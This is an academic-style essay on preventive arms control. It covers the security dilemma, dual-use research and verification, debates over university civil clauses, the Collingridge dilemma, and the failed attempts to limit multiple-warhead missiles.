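# Preventive Arms Control and the Early Assessment of Dual-Use Technologies

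## Arms control, dual use and technology assessment

In preventive arms control, states agree to limit a military technology before their armed forces introduce it. The idea draws on arms control, which strategists worked out around 1960 with nuclear war in mind, and on technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely consequences to inform decisions about it.

### What arms control is for

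Larsen (2009), in *An Introduction to Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, defines arms control as any agreement by which states regulate part of their military capability or potential. An agreement may limit how many missiles a state has, where its troops are stationed, how quickly its forces can go into action, or which types of weapon it may hold. Formal treaties are the most familiar form, but unilateral steps and unwritten understandings also count.

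Arms control differs from disarmament, which aims to reduce or abolish weapons. An arms control agreement can leave both sides heavily armed. It can even let one side build up to an agreed ceiling, if the resulting balance makes war less likely. Larsen recalls that many supporters of disarmament regarded Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin as traitors to the cause when they published *Strategy and Arms Control* in 1961.

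The premise that enemies can cooperate over their weapons seems odd, and it seemed even more so in the 1950s. In a Cold War essay reprinted in *Daedalus*, Schelling (2005) described "military collaboration with potential enemies" as a large, unexplored area. The political scientist Jervis writes in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that the field's fundamental postulate is that hostile states almost always share important interests in military policy. For example, two nuclear powers that disagree about everything else still have reason to avoid a war that would ruin both.

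That shared interest leads to three goals: avoiding war, limiting the damage if war occurs, and saving the cost of preparing for it. Schelling and Halperin listed them in 1961, and the list has hardly changed since. Reinhold and Reuter (2024) start from the same three goals in *Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace*, a chapter about computer attacks.

The goals of arms control can conflict. Reducing the risk of war can mean higher costs. *The Foundations of Arms Control* (Daase and Kuhn, 2025) gives the example of a state that spends heavily on better communications so that a false alarm is less likely to start a war. Limiting damage can also conflict with avoiding war. A very small nuclear warhead would destroy less than a large one, but the physicist Altmann (2005), in *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, expected that armed forces would be less reluctant to use it,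 and that its use could lead to the use of larger weapons.

Because of such conflicts, Altmann (2026) argues in *Military technology assessment and preventive arms control* that preventing war, above all nuclear war, should take precedence. The conflicts themselves show only that some ranking is necessary. Altmann puts war prevention first because he regards war as the systematic production of harm, so anyone who wants to prevent harm should first try to prevent war, and try to limit the suffering if that fails. He finds the same order in law, where the United Nations Charter addresses whether states may go to war and international humanitarian law governs their conduct once they have.

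Most analysts agree with the ranking, but the strategist Bernard Brodie dissented in 1976. He argued that a war between the United States and the Soviet Union was very unlikely and that nobody could limit its destruction if it came, so the sensible aim of arms control was to save money. Jervis sees considerable merit in this argument, but adds that arms control may have helped produce the stability that Brodie assumed. The argument is also weaker for a technology that does not yet exist as a weapon, because nobody knows how it would affect the risk of war.

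### The security dilemma

The security dilemma is the usual explanation for why states that want only to be safe would need help to stop arming. The political scientist John Herz introduced the term in 1950 for a situation in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the others less secure. Daase and Kuhn set out the assumptions behind it: states are the main actors in world politics, no world government or world police protects them, and no state can be sure what another intends.

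Two neighbouring countries, A and B, can end up in an arms race even if neither plans to attack. A's government buys more missiles so that it can repel an invasion. B's planners can count the missiles but cannot observe the motive, and a missile that can hit an invading army can usually also hit a neighbour's airfield. As a precaution, they assume the worst and buy missiles of their own. A's government sees this as proof that its original worry was justified, and buys again. Both countries have now spent a great deal, and each faces more weapons than it did at the start. Neither can safely stop alone, but both would be better off if they could agree to stop together and each could check that the other had done so.

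The dilemma has a faster and more dangerous form. Schelling described a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both might prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to, and each man's fear gives the other more reason to shoot. Between states, the danger is greatest when their weapons give a large advantage to whoever fires first. Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first, and much of arms control aims to preserve it.

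Inadvertent war explains less of the world's warfare than its prominence in the theory might suggest. Jervis points out that wars also begin because an aggressive state expects to gain from one and nobody deters it. British conciliation in the 1930s took full account of the other side's supposed security needs, and war followed. He also finds it hard to name a war that was inadvertent in the strict sense that both sides, once it had begun, would at once have preferred to return to the previous peace. He still does not discard the theory, because even an aggressive state can stumble into a war it does not want, and nuclear weapons expand the common interest that enemies have in restraint. Arms control therefore seems to address one route to war and leave others open.

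### From research to use

A weapon passes through several stages before anyone fires it, and a limit can in principle apply at any of them. The hypersonic glide vehicle is a good example because its history is recent and fairly well dated. A rocket launches the vehicle into space. It re-enters the atmosphere far short of its target, levels out at an altitude of about 100 kilometres and glides for thousands of kilometres, slowing from roughly 6 to 2 kilometres per second. Control flaps let it change course on the way. A defender can predict where an ordinary ballistic missile will land by tracking it through space, but can identify a glide vehicle's target only late in its flight.

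Basic research seeks knowledge without aiming at a particular product. Here that means learning how air behaves around a body moving at more than five times the speed of sound, which matters just as much to designers of returning spacecraft. Applied research uses that knowledge to solve a practical problem, such as making a skin that can survive the heat of a long glide. All this research is easy to overlook once the weapon exists. *A Brief Summary and Questions of Arms Control*, the conclusion to a set of case studies of military research, traces every piece of military hardware, down to the alloys and fuels, to a concerted research effort.

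In development, engineers design a specific vehicle and fit it to a rocket. Altmann (2020), in *Technology, Arms Control and World Order*, dates American hypersonic projects to the 1960s. After 2003, the United States developed glide vehicles for "conventional prompt global strike", a programme to hit distant targets quickly without nuclear warheads. Testing shows whether the design works. The United States conducted test flights in 2010 and 2011, and China began testing its own glide vehicles in 2014. Production means manufacture in quantity, and deployment gives the weapon to military units, as Russia did with its hypersonic missiles in 2018 and 2019. The last stage is use in war.

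This sequence is a simplification. In *New Military Technology, International Security and Preventive Arms Control*, Altmann (2017) presents a similar sequence that continues through modernisation to retirement, and calls it a linear model. The glide vehicle did not develop linearly. The United States ended its programme after the 2011 test, then started new ones in 2016 and gave them high priority. Russia intensified its hypersonic work in the 1980s and took about three decades to reach deployment. A technology can therefore be at different stages in different countries at the same time. According to these dates, in 2015 China was testing glide vehicles, Russia had yet to deploy its own and the United States was between programmes. Anyone who proposes to stop a weapon "at the testing stage" therefore has to specify which country's tests they mean.

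The security dilemma operates at every stage of the sequence. Altmann writes that Russia and China worked on glide vehicles to get around American missile defences, so a system that its owners regard as protection gave their rivals a reason to build a new means of attack. A modern weapon takes many years to produce, and a government that waited until a rival's version was in service would be years behind. Altmann therefore argues that the motive to match a rival already operates during research and development. He sees a milder version of the same pressure among allies, who worry about falling too far behind a leading partner to fight alongside it.

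### Dual use and verification

Much of the knowledge, material and equipment that goes into weapons is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both peaceful and hostile ends. For example, the gene-editing method CRISPR/Cas9 has made it far easier to alter DNA since 2012. Researchers hope to cure inherited diseases with it, but a weapons programme could use it to create new biological agents. Similarly, a 3D printer that makes spare parts for a factory might also make components for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, because it builds whatever shape the data file describes. As such tools become cheaper and more common, it becomes harder to prevent proliferation, in which more actors acquire weapons or the means to make them.

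Dual use is a matter of degree, and for many technologies the degree changes as they develop from research into a finished product. A finished glide vehicle has hardly any civilian use, but the research on heat and airflow behind it has many. Early limits are therefore awkward, because the closer a restriction comes to basic research, the more peaceful work it is likely to affect.

Dual use also complicates verification, the process of checking that parties to an agreement comply. States can verify some things from a distance. Photographs from the American Corona spy satellites, taken a year apart in 1961 and 1962, show a Soviet missile base under construction at Yur'ya in Russia, the first intercontinental missile complex that analysts identified in Corona images. Smaller objects require closer inspection. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles,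 inspectors were permanently stationed at missile factories. Other agreements rely on data exchanges, or on international bodies whose inspectors visit sites and take samples.

No verification system gives certainty. It can realistically aim to make cheating expensive and likely to be detected, so that complying does not leave a state at the mercy of one that cheats. Inspectors who find dual-use equipment can also infer little about its purpose from its presence alone. Drawing on research on verification, Daase and Kuhn note that states tend to accept intrusive inspections when they already trust each other to some extent and therefore need inspections least.

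### Assessing and regulating technology, at home and between rivals

Technology assessment developed around civilian technology. Its practitioners study how a new product or process might affect people, the environment and society, early enough for lawmakers and the public to avoid the worst effects. They look mostly for harmful side effects, such as accidents, pollution or misuse by a few offenders.

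Weapons do not fit this pattern because they are meant to cause harm. Altmann therefore argues that military technology assessment should determine whether a technology would make war more likely or more terrible, and then look for ways to prevent that, including limits on the technology itself. He distinguishes this from the far more common work in which defence ministries and think tanks study how a new weapon could strengthen their own side. The two kinds of work overlap, and their technical analysis may be identical. Their concerns can also coincide, since a general who believes in nuclear deterrence has as much reason as a peace researcher to dislike a weapon that gives an advantage to whoever strikes first.

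Technology assessment has mostly neglected military technology. By Altmann's count, the German parliament's technology assessment office has devoted only a handful of its 188 reports to it, and the textbooks he cites omit it. He finds this odd, given the potential damage. The neglect may be partly due to a practical difficulty, since assessments are normally done for a government that can act on them by passing a law.

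If an assessment finds a danger in a gene-editing technique that commercial laboratories use, the government can require a licence, send inspectors and prosecute companies that break the rules. It has police and courts to enforce its decisions, and most citizens accept the intrusion for the sake of safety. International regulation is looser, and economic competition causes some friction, but states can agree on common standards and each can enforce them on its own territory.

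When a laboratory belongs to a defence ministry, the state that would have to regulate the work also orders it, pays for it and keeps it secret. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions provides some domestic restraint by requiring states to check that new weapons are consistent with humanitarian law. But the state that wants the weapon does the checking, and a weapon that passes can still make war more likely. Restraining another state's laboratory is harder still, because no authority stands above both states to issue licences or send inspectors. Both must freely agree to any limit, and in doing so give up military strength they might want if war came.

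Secrecy makes it harder for states to agree to arms control, a problem Altmann calls the verification dilemma. Without reliable checks, each side suspects the other of cheating and so has a motive to cheat as well, but thorough checks may expose weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a surprise attack. Altmann proposes combining limited openness with careful procedures, which negotiators have to devise afresh for each kind of weapon. Larsen calls arms control a high-stakes gamble, in which a state makes its safety depend partly on a rival's good faith. States have nevertheless made many such agreements, because an agreement can give them security with fewer weapons than they would otherwise feel obliged to hold.

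States join treaties voluntarily and can leave them, whereas a company must follow the safety laws of the country in which it operates. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits anti-personnel landmines, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine raised the likelihood of a major war on NATO's eastern flank.

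## What counts as preventive arms control

### Competing definitions

Writers on preventive arms control all want states to act early, but their definitions differ on how early and on what states should limit. In *Vorbeugende Rüstungskontrolle* (2000), Götz Neuneck and Reinhard Mutz define preventive arms control by its aims, which are "limiting, interrupting or terminating" the research and development behind a weapon, and/or forbidding armed forces to use the resulting weapons in combat. Governments could therefore meet this definition by stopping a laboratory's project, or by letting it continue and agreeing never to fight with the weapons it produces.

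Petermann, Sacher and Wennrich (1996) give a more guarded definition in *Kontrollkriterien für die Bewertung und Entscheidung bezüglich neuer Technologien im Rüstungsbereich*, written for the German parliament's technology assessment office (TAB). In their definition, preventive arms control starts as early as possible in research and development. It uses a set of criteria to judge whether a risky technology should be developed further and, if so, how governments should shape it. They add that it must not restrict the freedom of research unnecessarily, ignore legitimate security interests or unduly harm German competitiveness, but admit that these conditions may conflict with prevention.

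Quantitative arms control limits how many weapons, such as missiles, each side may have. Qualitative arms control removes or restricts a particular military option, such as a type of missile. Petermann and colleagues treat preventive arms control as a form of qualitative arms control that targets options states might have in future and would rather not face.

Altmann's 2026 article limits preventive arms control to technologies or systems "not (yet) introduced into the armed forces". Dickow, Hansel and Mutschler use nearly the same limit in *Präventive Rüstungskontrolle* (2015). They prefer that states act during research and development, but require only that control come before procurement and deployment.

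These definitions are mostly compatible, but they differ on research. Petermann and colleagues' concept is the broadest in principle, covering all research and development regardless of who funds it, but they focus mainly on publicly funded research that is declared as military, which they think a government has both a right and a duty to steer. Because a private company's civilian research involves other people's legal rights, they would mostly have the state observe it and influence it through political signals and economic incentives, using orders and prohibitions only where necessary.

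Dickow and colleagues see little sense in banning whole branches of technology and would prohibit only specific technologies that someone is developing for military use. Their model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which covered a radar or a rocket only if a state had built, deployed or tested it for missile defence, so engineers could go on improving radars and rockets for space travel. Altmann allows for limits either on a technology itself or only on its military uses, and expects assessors to work out in each case how much civilian activity a limit would have to cover.

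In practice, states have favoured the narrower view. Petermann and colleagues reviewed the American-Soviet nuclear treaties and found that negotiators had limited production, testing and deployment, and sometimes development, but had not tried to stop research directly, even where the preventive intent was unmistakable. The clearest exception is Iraq, where United Nations resolutions after the 1991 Gulf War prohibited nuclear research and development as well as manufacture. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* calls this new because arms control agreements had never covered research and development. That seems right for research, but the 1972 treaty did restrict the development of some systems. The Security Council imposed the Iraqi ban on a defeated state, so it is poor evidence of what states would accept voluntarily.

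The definitions also differ on whether preventive arms control requires an agreement. In 2005, Altmann used the term for a process of study that ends when researchers have devised possible limits and ways to verify them. Negotiations would follow "afterwards" if all went well, so preventive arms control could be complete before any government had agreed to anything. Petermann and colleagues also include national politics, and their proposals range from better information for the parliamentary committees on defence, foreign affairs and the budget to an international register of weapons research. It is clearer to call the study military technology assessment and to keep "preventive arms control" for the limits that states agree on.

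### Measures that resemble it

Export controls are the measure most easily mistaken for preventive arms control. These laws require companies and universities to get permission before sending military goods, or certain dual-use goods and knowledge, abroad. The exporting state gives up some sales but can still develop and deploy such weapons itself, whereas preventive arms control limits each party's own forces.

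Limits among the advanced countries and export restrictions can work together. When Altmann considered weapons based on nanotechnology, he thought it unlikely that terrorists or armed groups in failed states could develop them unaided, and more likely that they would obtain what the advanced countries had already built. He therefore expected limits among the advanced countries to keep such weapons out of other hands too, especially if export restrictions supplemented them. He also noted that recipient countries mistrust the suppliers' motives, and suggested including them in the arrangement. They have some reason for mistrust, because the focus of export controls has shifted since the 1980s from the East-West conflict to relations between North and South, according to Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues (2025) in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities*.

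Non-proliferation policy aims to stop weapons from spreading. Altmann distinguishes horizontal proliferation, in which more countries acquire a weapon, from vertical proliferation, in which countries that have it acquire more or newer types. Most non-proliferation policy deals with horizontal proliferation and assumes that someone already has the weapon, whereas preventive arms control aims to keep it out of every party's forces. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which Altmann lists among the treaties with preventive elements, has features of both. It set a limit before introduction for countries that had no nuclear weapons and renounced them, but it came more than two decades after the weapons were first introduced.

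Whether a ban on using a weapon is preventive depends on when states adopt it. Armies had laid anti-personnel mines for generations before the Mine Ban Treaty, so that treaty was a response to harm already done. States agreed on the 1995 protocol against blinding lasers before any army had adopted them, and most writers count it as preventive although its central rule concerns use. Neuneck and Mutz allow for such cases in the second half of their definition.

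A moratorium, or temporary limit, can count as preventive arms control. In 2005 Altmann proposed a ten-year moratorium on non-medical body manipulation, meaning implants or drugs that would enhance healthy soldiers. He wanted society to debate the benefits and risks before armed forces made their use routine. The moratorium would qualify if states agreed to it.

A pause at the deployment stage prevents much less than an earlier one. *Risiken und Chancen neuer Technologien* (2026), from the German peace research institutes' joint annual report, the Friedensgutachten, recommends that Germany seek a moratorium on deploying new land-based missiles with ranges of roughly 500 to 5,500 kilometres, together with reciprocal transparency. A halt to deployment alone would let research and testing continue, so a state could end the pause closer to fielding a missile than it was at the start.

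Civil clauses are commitments by universities or research institutes to work only for peaceful purposes. They resemble preventive arms control in that they apply very early, sometimes to basic research, but each clause binds only one institution, and no rival gives up anything in return. Civil clauses also don't distinguish between projects by how dangerous they are. A strict clause would exclude work on a missile suited to surprise attack, but also military work on more reliable early warning, which might make war less likely.

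### Some hard cases

If preventive arms control is defined by whether a weapon has been introduced into the armed forces, a ban can still be preventive after states have tested the weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union had both tested missile defences several times before they signed the 1972 treaty, and Dickow and colleagues still find its effect clearly preventive. A ban on hypersonic glide vehicles in 2015 would also have qualified, although the United States and China had both flown them. It would have prevented less than a ban in 2005, because engineers in both countries had learned a great deal in between. The 1972 treaty also included ordinary quantitative arms control. It forbade the development of sea-based, air-based and space-based defences, but set a ceiling on fixed land-based defences.

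A one-sided export rule that slows a rival is harder to classify. Suppose a country stops selling advanced chips to its rival, and the rival's army receives a new targeting system three years later than planned. Like preventive arms control, the rule acts before a military technology is introduced. But the rival has agreed to nothing, and the seller may be building the same system as fast as it can. Larsen does count unilateral steps as arms control, but he defines it as states regulating their own military capability, whereas this rule restricts another state's. The Friedensgutachten treats export controls between the United States and China as part of their rivalry, alongside industrial policy and disputes over rare earths. That classification seems better, unless the two countries also agree to restrain themselves.

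Some treaties ban existing weapons from new places. Altmann includes the Antarctic and Outer Space Treaties in his list without reservation, while Petermann and colleagues count such agreements only under a "comprehensive" understanding of preventive arms control. Their hesitation is reasonable, because nuclear weapons had been in service for years when states agreed not to put them in orbit. The agreement prevented only a new way of deploying them.

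### The dispute over civil clauses

Civil clauses originated in the Allied occupation of Germany. When the Technical University of Berlin opened in 1946, the occupying powers prohibited military research there because its predecessor had helped to develop the V2 rocket. The nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe followed in 1956. Altmann and colleagues count more than 70 German universities and research institutions with such clauses. Outside Germany, the Science Council of Japan made a similar commitment in 1950, pledging never to take part in research for war, and the 1954 convention of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, excludes any "concern with work for military requirements".

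CERN provides some evidence that such a rule can change behaviour. The physicist John Ellis, a contributor to the same volume, recalls that CERN broke off talks with one institute after learning that it worked on ballistic missiles. The missile work presumably continued without CERN. Where a partner does both civilian and military research, CERN works only with the civilian groups, and Ellis reports that a fence across the campus separates them from their military colleagues.

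These clauses are now under pressure because European governments want civilian science to contribute to rearmament. A 2026 analysis by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes the growth of research that is "dual-use by design", in which scientists consider and enable both civilian and military applications from the start. The United States has long funded such work. Europe has mostly kept civilian and military research separate. Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme for 2021 to 2027, funds only research with an exclusively civilian focus, while the European Defence Fund pays for military projects.

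That separation is weakening. In December 2025 the EU adopted a regulation that exempted one part of Horizon Europe, a fund for start-ups close to market, from the civilian-only rule. The European Commission has also proposed opening the whole 2028 to 2034 programme to dual-use projects. SIPRI traces the change to rearmament, economic competition and the example of Ukraine, which has built civilian technology into its weapons, especially its drones.

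Supporters argue that Europe cannot afford two separate research systems. *Making the most of EU research and innovation investments*, a report written in support of the change, calls dual use by design vital to Europe's security, competitiveness and prosperity. It also proposes safeguards, including ethics and safety committees in research institutions, an incident-reporting system, and the principle "as open as possible, as secure as necessary".

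The sharpest opposition comes from FONAS, an association of researchers in German-speaking countries who study disarmament using science and engineering. In a February 2025 statement, which Altmann and colleagues summarise, FONAS demanded that governments maintain and strengthen the separation of civilian and military research, and that universities take a clear stand against the militarisation of science. It also demanded stronger civil clauses. Its main argument is that without a civil clause, each scientist has to decide alone whether to refuse military work, at a time when accepting it increasingly helps scientists win grants and advance their careers. FONAS also expects secrecy rules to shut out foreign colleagues.

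Bavaria, by contrast, passed a law in 2024 that presses universities to cooperate with the armed forces and prohibits civil clauses. In March 2026 a court ruled, according to SIPRI, that the state may prohibit the clauses but may not oblige universities to cooperate with the military.

The Friedensgutachten rejects both positions. It considers civil clauses mainly symbolic, a reminder that science bears some responsibility for peace, because they cannot override the freedom of research that the German constitution guarantees. That freedom also protects scientists from being forced into military work. The Friedensgutachten therefore advises against both banning the clauses and making cooperation compulsory. It also argues that extending the clauses would achieve little, since in many fields nobody can separate civilian from military use. It would rather have universities protect sensitive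 results from theft, espionage and misuse. FONAS has the stronger argument about incentives, which the constitution does not remove. But civilian and military uses are hard to separate, and contributors to the volume containing the FONAS statement concede that a clause cannot keep civilian research free of military relevance.

SIPRI focuses on what export controls would have to do if dual-use research grows. The EU exempts basic research from these controls. Officials often use a nine-step scale of technological maturity to decide what is basic, and they usually exempt the lowest two steps. This makes less sense when a project at the lowest step is already aimed at a military application. More small university spin-offs would also handle sensitive knowledge, and licensing authorities have trouble even finding these companies. SIPRI suggests that funding agencies ask about export controls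 in their application forms and, where relevant, fund only organisations that have a compliance programme. Héau (2025), a SIPRI researcher, warns that universities already struggle to apply export controls and that new research security rules could make this harder.

Petermann and colleagues observed in 1996 that it is often extremely difficult to tell when and where civilian and military development separate. Dual-use by design deliberately keeps them together, which would make it harder to write an arms control limit that depends on a device's purpose, as the 1972 treaty did. But if scientists have to describe military applications in their grant proposals, and the proposals are not secret, assessors may learn of those applications earlier than they would from a nominally civilian project.

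## The argument for acting before deployment

A government that accepts an early limit gives up a weapon that nobody has yet seen work, because of a danger that nobody has yet seen either. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Some new technologies would make war likelier or worse.
2. Limits get harder to agree as money, jobs and military doctrine gather around a weapon.
3. Analysts can know enough at an early stage to act on.
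4. Rivals agree more easily while none of them has an advantage.

The argument for early limits depends on both premises. If late limits worked as well, governments could wait to see how a weapon turned out. And early limits would restrict technologies more or less at random if nobody could tell the dangerous ones from the harmless ones in advance.

### Which weapons make war likelier

Petermann and colleagues expect a new military technology to raise the risk of war mainly when it shortens warning times, speeds up targeting, or gives an attacker a real or apparent advantage. Such weapons weaken crisis stability because the side that strikes first benefits.

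The standard example is the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, which lets one missile send several nuclear warheads to different targets. Suppose two rivals each keep 100 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 100 destroys 50 silos and has none left, while the victim still has 50. If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker can aim two at all 100 silos with only 67 missiles and keep 33 in reserve. Each side then has to worry that the other will strike first. Real arsenals were less vulnerable because both superpowers also had missiles on submarines, which an attack on silos could not reach.

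Technology is only one cause of instability. Petermann and colleagues also mention how a country organises its forces, what strategy it follows and what threats it believes it faces. Some innovations, such as more reliable weapons and better reconnaissance, have made the nuclear balance safer. A government can sometimes remove the danger by reorganising its forces instead of banning anything. If it is worried about its silos, for example, it can move more of its missiles to sea. The premise still holds, since it concerns only some technologies, but it does not follow that limiting the technology is always the right remedy.

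### Why delay makes limits harder

Weapons projects gain defenders as they grow. Research institutes, the separate armed services, arms companies, ministries and parliaments help shape a project, each with its own aims. According to Petermann and colleagues, by the time the uses of a technology are clear, its backers have invested heavily, engineers have ruled out some of the alternatives, and the project is hard to redirect.

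Budget rules can make this worse. In Germany in the 1990s, the defence ministry had to submit contracts worth more than 50 million marks to a parliamentary budget group. Projects just under that limit could go ahead without this step and narrow the choices parliament would have later. Petermann and colleagues raised the option of lowering the limit to 20 million marks, partly because research projects cost least at the start. Under the existing rule, members of parliament examined a project most closely once it had become expensive to stop.

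Limits adopted after deployment also come when engineers already know how to build the weapon. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles prohibited possession, production and flight tests but did not restrict research and development. Petermann and colleagues find this sensible, partly because both countries had long known how to make such missiles. But a state that has built a weapon before can usually build it again faster than a state that never has, which makes breakout (a rapid move from permitted activity to a banned weapon) easier.

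Governments have given up weapons they already owned in large numbers, which is the best evidence against the premise that limits get harder with time. The 1987 treaty abolished a whole class of missiles, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans weapons that armies had used since the First World War. Petermann and colleagues note that the most consequential agreements came as the Cold War was ending, which suggests that the Soviet Union's withdrawal from the arms race produced them. If so, relations between rivals matter more than the age of the weapon. Other things being equal, limits probably do get harder with time, but relations can improve a great deal, and a government that waits is partly betting that they will.

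### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge set out the classic version of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, and by the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. He cited the example of a British royal commission in the early years of the motor car, which thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads.

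The dilemma is awkward for anyone who favours early limits, because governments should act early if change becomes harder with time, but they will not know what to act on if nobody can foresee the need for change. Petermann and colleagues describe the same problem for military technology. The modern cruise missile, for example, combined miniature electronics, better engines and a new way of navigating by the terrain below, and someone studying any one of these might well have failed to foresee the weapon. Research on the neutron bomb began as work on a warhead for missile defence. Long-range missiles gradually became accurate enough to destroy hardened silos, and few people could have predicted when that would happen.

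Collingridge distrusted forecasts but did not conclude that control was hopeless. He advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could correct later, which meant keeping technologies flexible, limiting the harm from mistakes and looking actively for signs of error. For weapons, this advice supports restraint in at least one respect, because a state can usually resume a suspended test programme but cannot easily undo a deployment once a rival has built a counter to it.

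Others have questioned whether assessors know as little early on as the dilemma implies. Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt argued in *Collingridge's Dilemma and Technoscience* (2010) that much modern research has recognisable purposes from the start, which an assessor can examine before any product exists. This is easier in some fields than in others. Petermann and colleagues thought that a mainly military purpose would be visible even in application-oriented basic research on stealth technology, beam weapons and electromagnetic guns. But they also found almost no civilian technology without some military relevance, so an assessor cannot use relevance alone to decide which technologies are a concern.

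In answering the dilemma, they accept that early study can identify trends and possible futures but cannot provide forecasts, and that, like all early planning, it gives politicians an uncertain basis for decisions. They therefore recommend watching technologies continuously and acting once a technology is clear enough for people to form an informed opinion about its unwanted effects. That moment differs from case to case. They consider a technology easier to judge when engineers are designing and assembling a whole system than when they are still working on its parts.

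The premise also requires less than a forecast of whether a weapon will work. An analyst in 1965 could not have known whether MIRVs would work, but could have calculated the threat to missile silos if they did. Assessors can often make such conditional judgements early, provided that someone has thought of the weapon. How often they have got them right is an empirical question that the logic of the dilemma cannot settle.

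### Müller's objection

Rivals would plausibly agree to a ban more easily before any of them is ahead. While nobody knows who would win a race, each government has to consider that it might lose, and a ban would require them all to give up about the same amount. Once one government leads, a ban would take away its advantage and benefit the others.

The political scientist Harald Müller drew nearly the opposite conclusion in 1996. He argued that military and civilian planners will not give up a project for the sake of arms control as long as they cannot fully judge the new weapon's potential. This plausibly describes how cautious officials behave. If a technology might prove either useless or decisive, they will probably fund it, because missing a decisive weapon would be the worse mistake. Each rival then has a reason to continue because of the same ignorance that is supposed to make them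 equal.

Müller did not oppose early limits. He advised Petermann and colleagues on their report and wrote one of the options they included, a plan for an international register of weapons research.

A further problem with the premise is that a country can have an advantage before it has a weapon. If its laboratories are better than its rivals', it may expect from the beginning to win the race. Petermann and colleagues acknowledged that the United States, France and Britain regarded technological superiority as central to their security. They found little interest in cooperative restraint among large industrial countries or large developing ones. Interest came, or might come, from medium-sized members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, so the countries most willing to accept early limits were not the ones most likely to build the weapons first.

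The advice to act once a technology is clear enough to judge partly answers Müller, because planners would not have to renounce something they cannot assess. The proposed register might make that judgment possible sooner. Governments would briefly describe each weapons research project they fund above a certain size, and a government that failed to report would lose access to the others' information. The reports would be voluntary and, at least at first, nobody would verify them.

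But as planners learn more about a weapon, they also learn what they would be giving up. Rivals should find it easy to agree on limiting a disappointing weapon, though the agreement will achieve little. If the weapon proves powerful, the side in the lead may want to keep it. The reply is strongest for weapons that would leave every side worse off once all had them, as in the silo example. In its general form, the premise about rivals seems the weakest of the four. A more defensible claim is that rivals have their best chance of agreeing after they understand a weapon and before any of them has built it. That interval may be short, and for some weapons it may not exist.

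### Multiple warheads as a historical test

MIRVs are a good test of the argument because the superpowers were already negotiating over strategic weapons when the technology entered service. The United States first flew MIRVs in August 1968. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969, and the first MIRVed Minuteman missiles entered service in June 1970. The Soviet Union did not test its own MIRVs until 1973.

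Some people saw the danger of MIRVs before deployment. In 1969 Senator Edward Brooke introduced a resolution calling for a suspension of MIRV tests. In April 1970 the Senate passed a broader version by 72 votes to 6, urging the United States and the Soviet Union to stop deploying further strategic nuclear weapons.

That spring the negotiators exchanged proposals for a MIRV ban. The American proposal would have prohibited testing and deployment, with inspections on Soviet territory, but would have allowed production. The Soviet proposal would have prohibited production and deployment but allowed testing. Each proposal suited the side that made it. The United States had been testing MIRVs for more than a year and a half, and the Soviet Union had not yet made its first test flight. A test ban would have prevented that flight, whereas continued testing would have let the Soviet Union catch up.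 The American demand for inspections was another obstacle.

The 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads, an omission that Petermann and colleagues call deliberate. The United States and the Soviet Union then competed to put more warheads on each missile. American officials had justified MIRVs partly as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, but they continued to deploy them after the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had severely restricted those defences. By then the programme had become entrenched, as the argument would lead one to expect, because it had other justifications, such as the number of targets it could cover.

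Later attempts to limit MIRVs had only partial success. The SALT II treaty of 1979 did not correct the omission. START I, signed in 1991, began to reduce the number of warheads, and START II, signed in 1993, would have eliminated MIRVs on land-based missiles. Petermann and colleagues expected in 1996 that the two treaties would repair the damage for land-based missiles. But START II never entered into force, and in 2002 Russia declared itself no longer bound by it.

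The MIRV case supports the premises about danger, early knowledge and entrenchment fairly well, but it is harder to interpret on the question of rivals. The American lead in testing helped make the two sides' terms incompatible, which suggests that they should have started talks earlier. But they held no strategic arms talks before the first flight, so nobody knows whether they would have agreed then. Müller's objection gives some reason to doubt that they would have, since neither side's planners had yet seen a MIRV work. Henry Kissinger, the American national security adviser during the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully in 1969 and 1970 about the implications of a world with MIRVs.

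### Lost benefits and the precautionary principle

Even a well-aimed early limit may deprive armed forces of better means of legitimate defence, or prevent companies and scientists from developing something useful. These losses are hard to estimate because the technology was never built or used.

Narrowly drawn limits can reduce the harm to civilian uses. Altmann suggested several examples to Petermann and colleagues. A ban on mobile particle accelerators above a certain average beam power would prevent particle-beam weapons without affecting fixed research and industrial machines. A ban on adaptive optics, which correct for atmospheric blurring, could cover only systems with the cooling that a high-power laser weapon needs, so astronomers could continue to use uncooled versions.

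Altmann's third example shows how uncertain the civilian benefits sacrificed by a ban can be. He proposed banning laser fusion research, which can help designers of hydrogen bombs, while permitting fusion with beams of heavy ions as a possible source of energy. In December 2022, American researchers used lasers to get more energy from a fusion target than the lasers had delivered to it. Heavy-ion fusion has produced no comparable result. A ban in 1996 would have slowed some weapons research, but it would also have stopped the more productive of the two approaches. Petermann and colleagues themselves reported that their discussions with experts had shown how difficult it is to find effective limits that do not hinder civilian research.

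Supporters of early action can appeal to a duty of precaution. German law already requires the state to guard against risks that may appear only later, for instance in nuclear energy, genetic engineering and medicines. Petermann and colleagues think the same duty applies in principle to military technology. However, the German defence ministry's procedures did not require it to assess a new weapon's effect on arms control before buying it, although it had to assess the effect on the environment.

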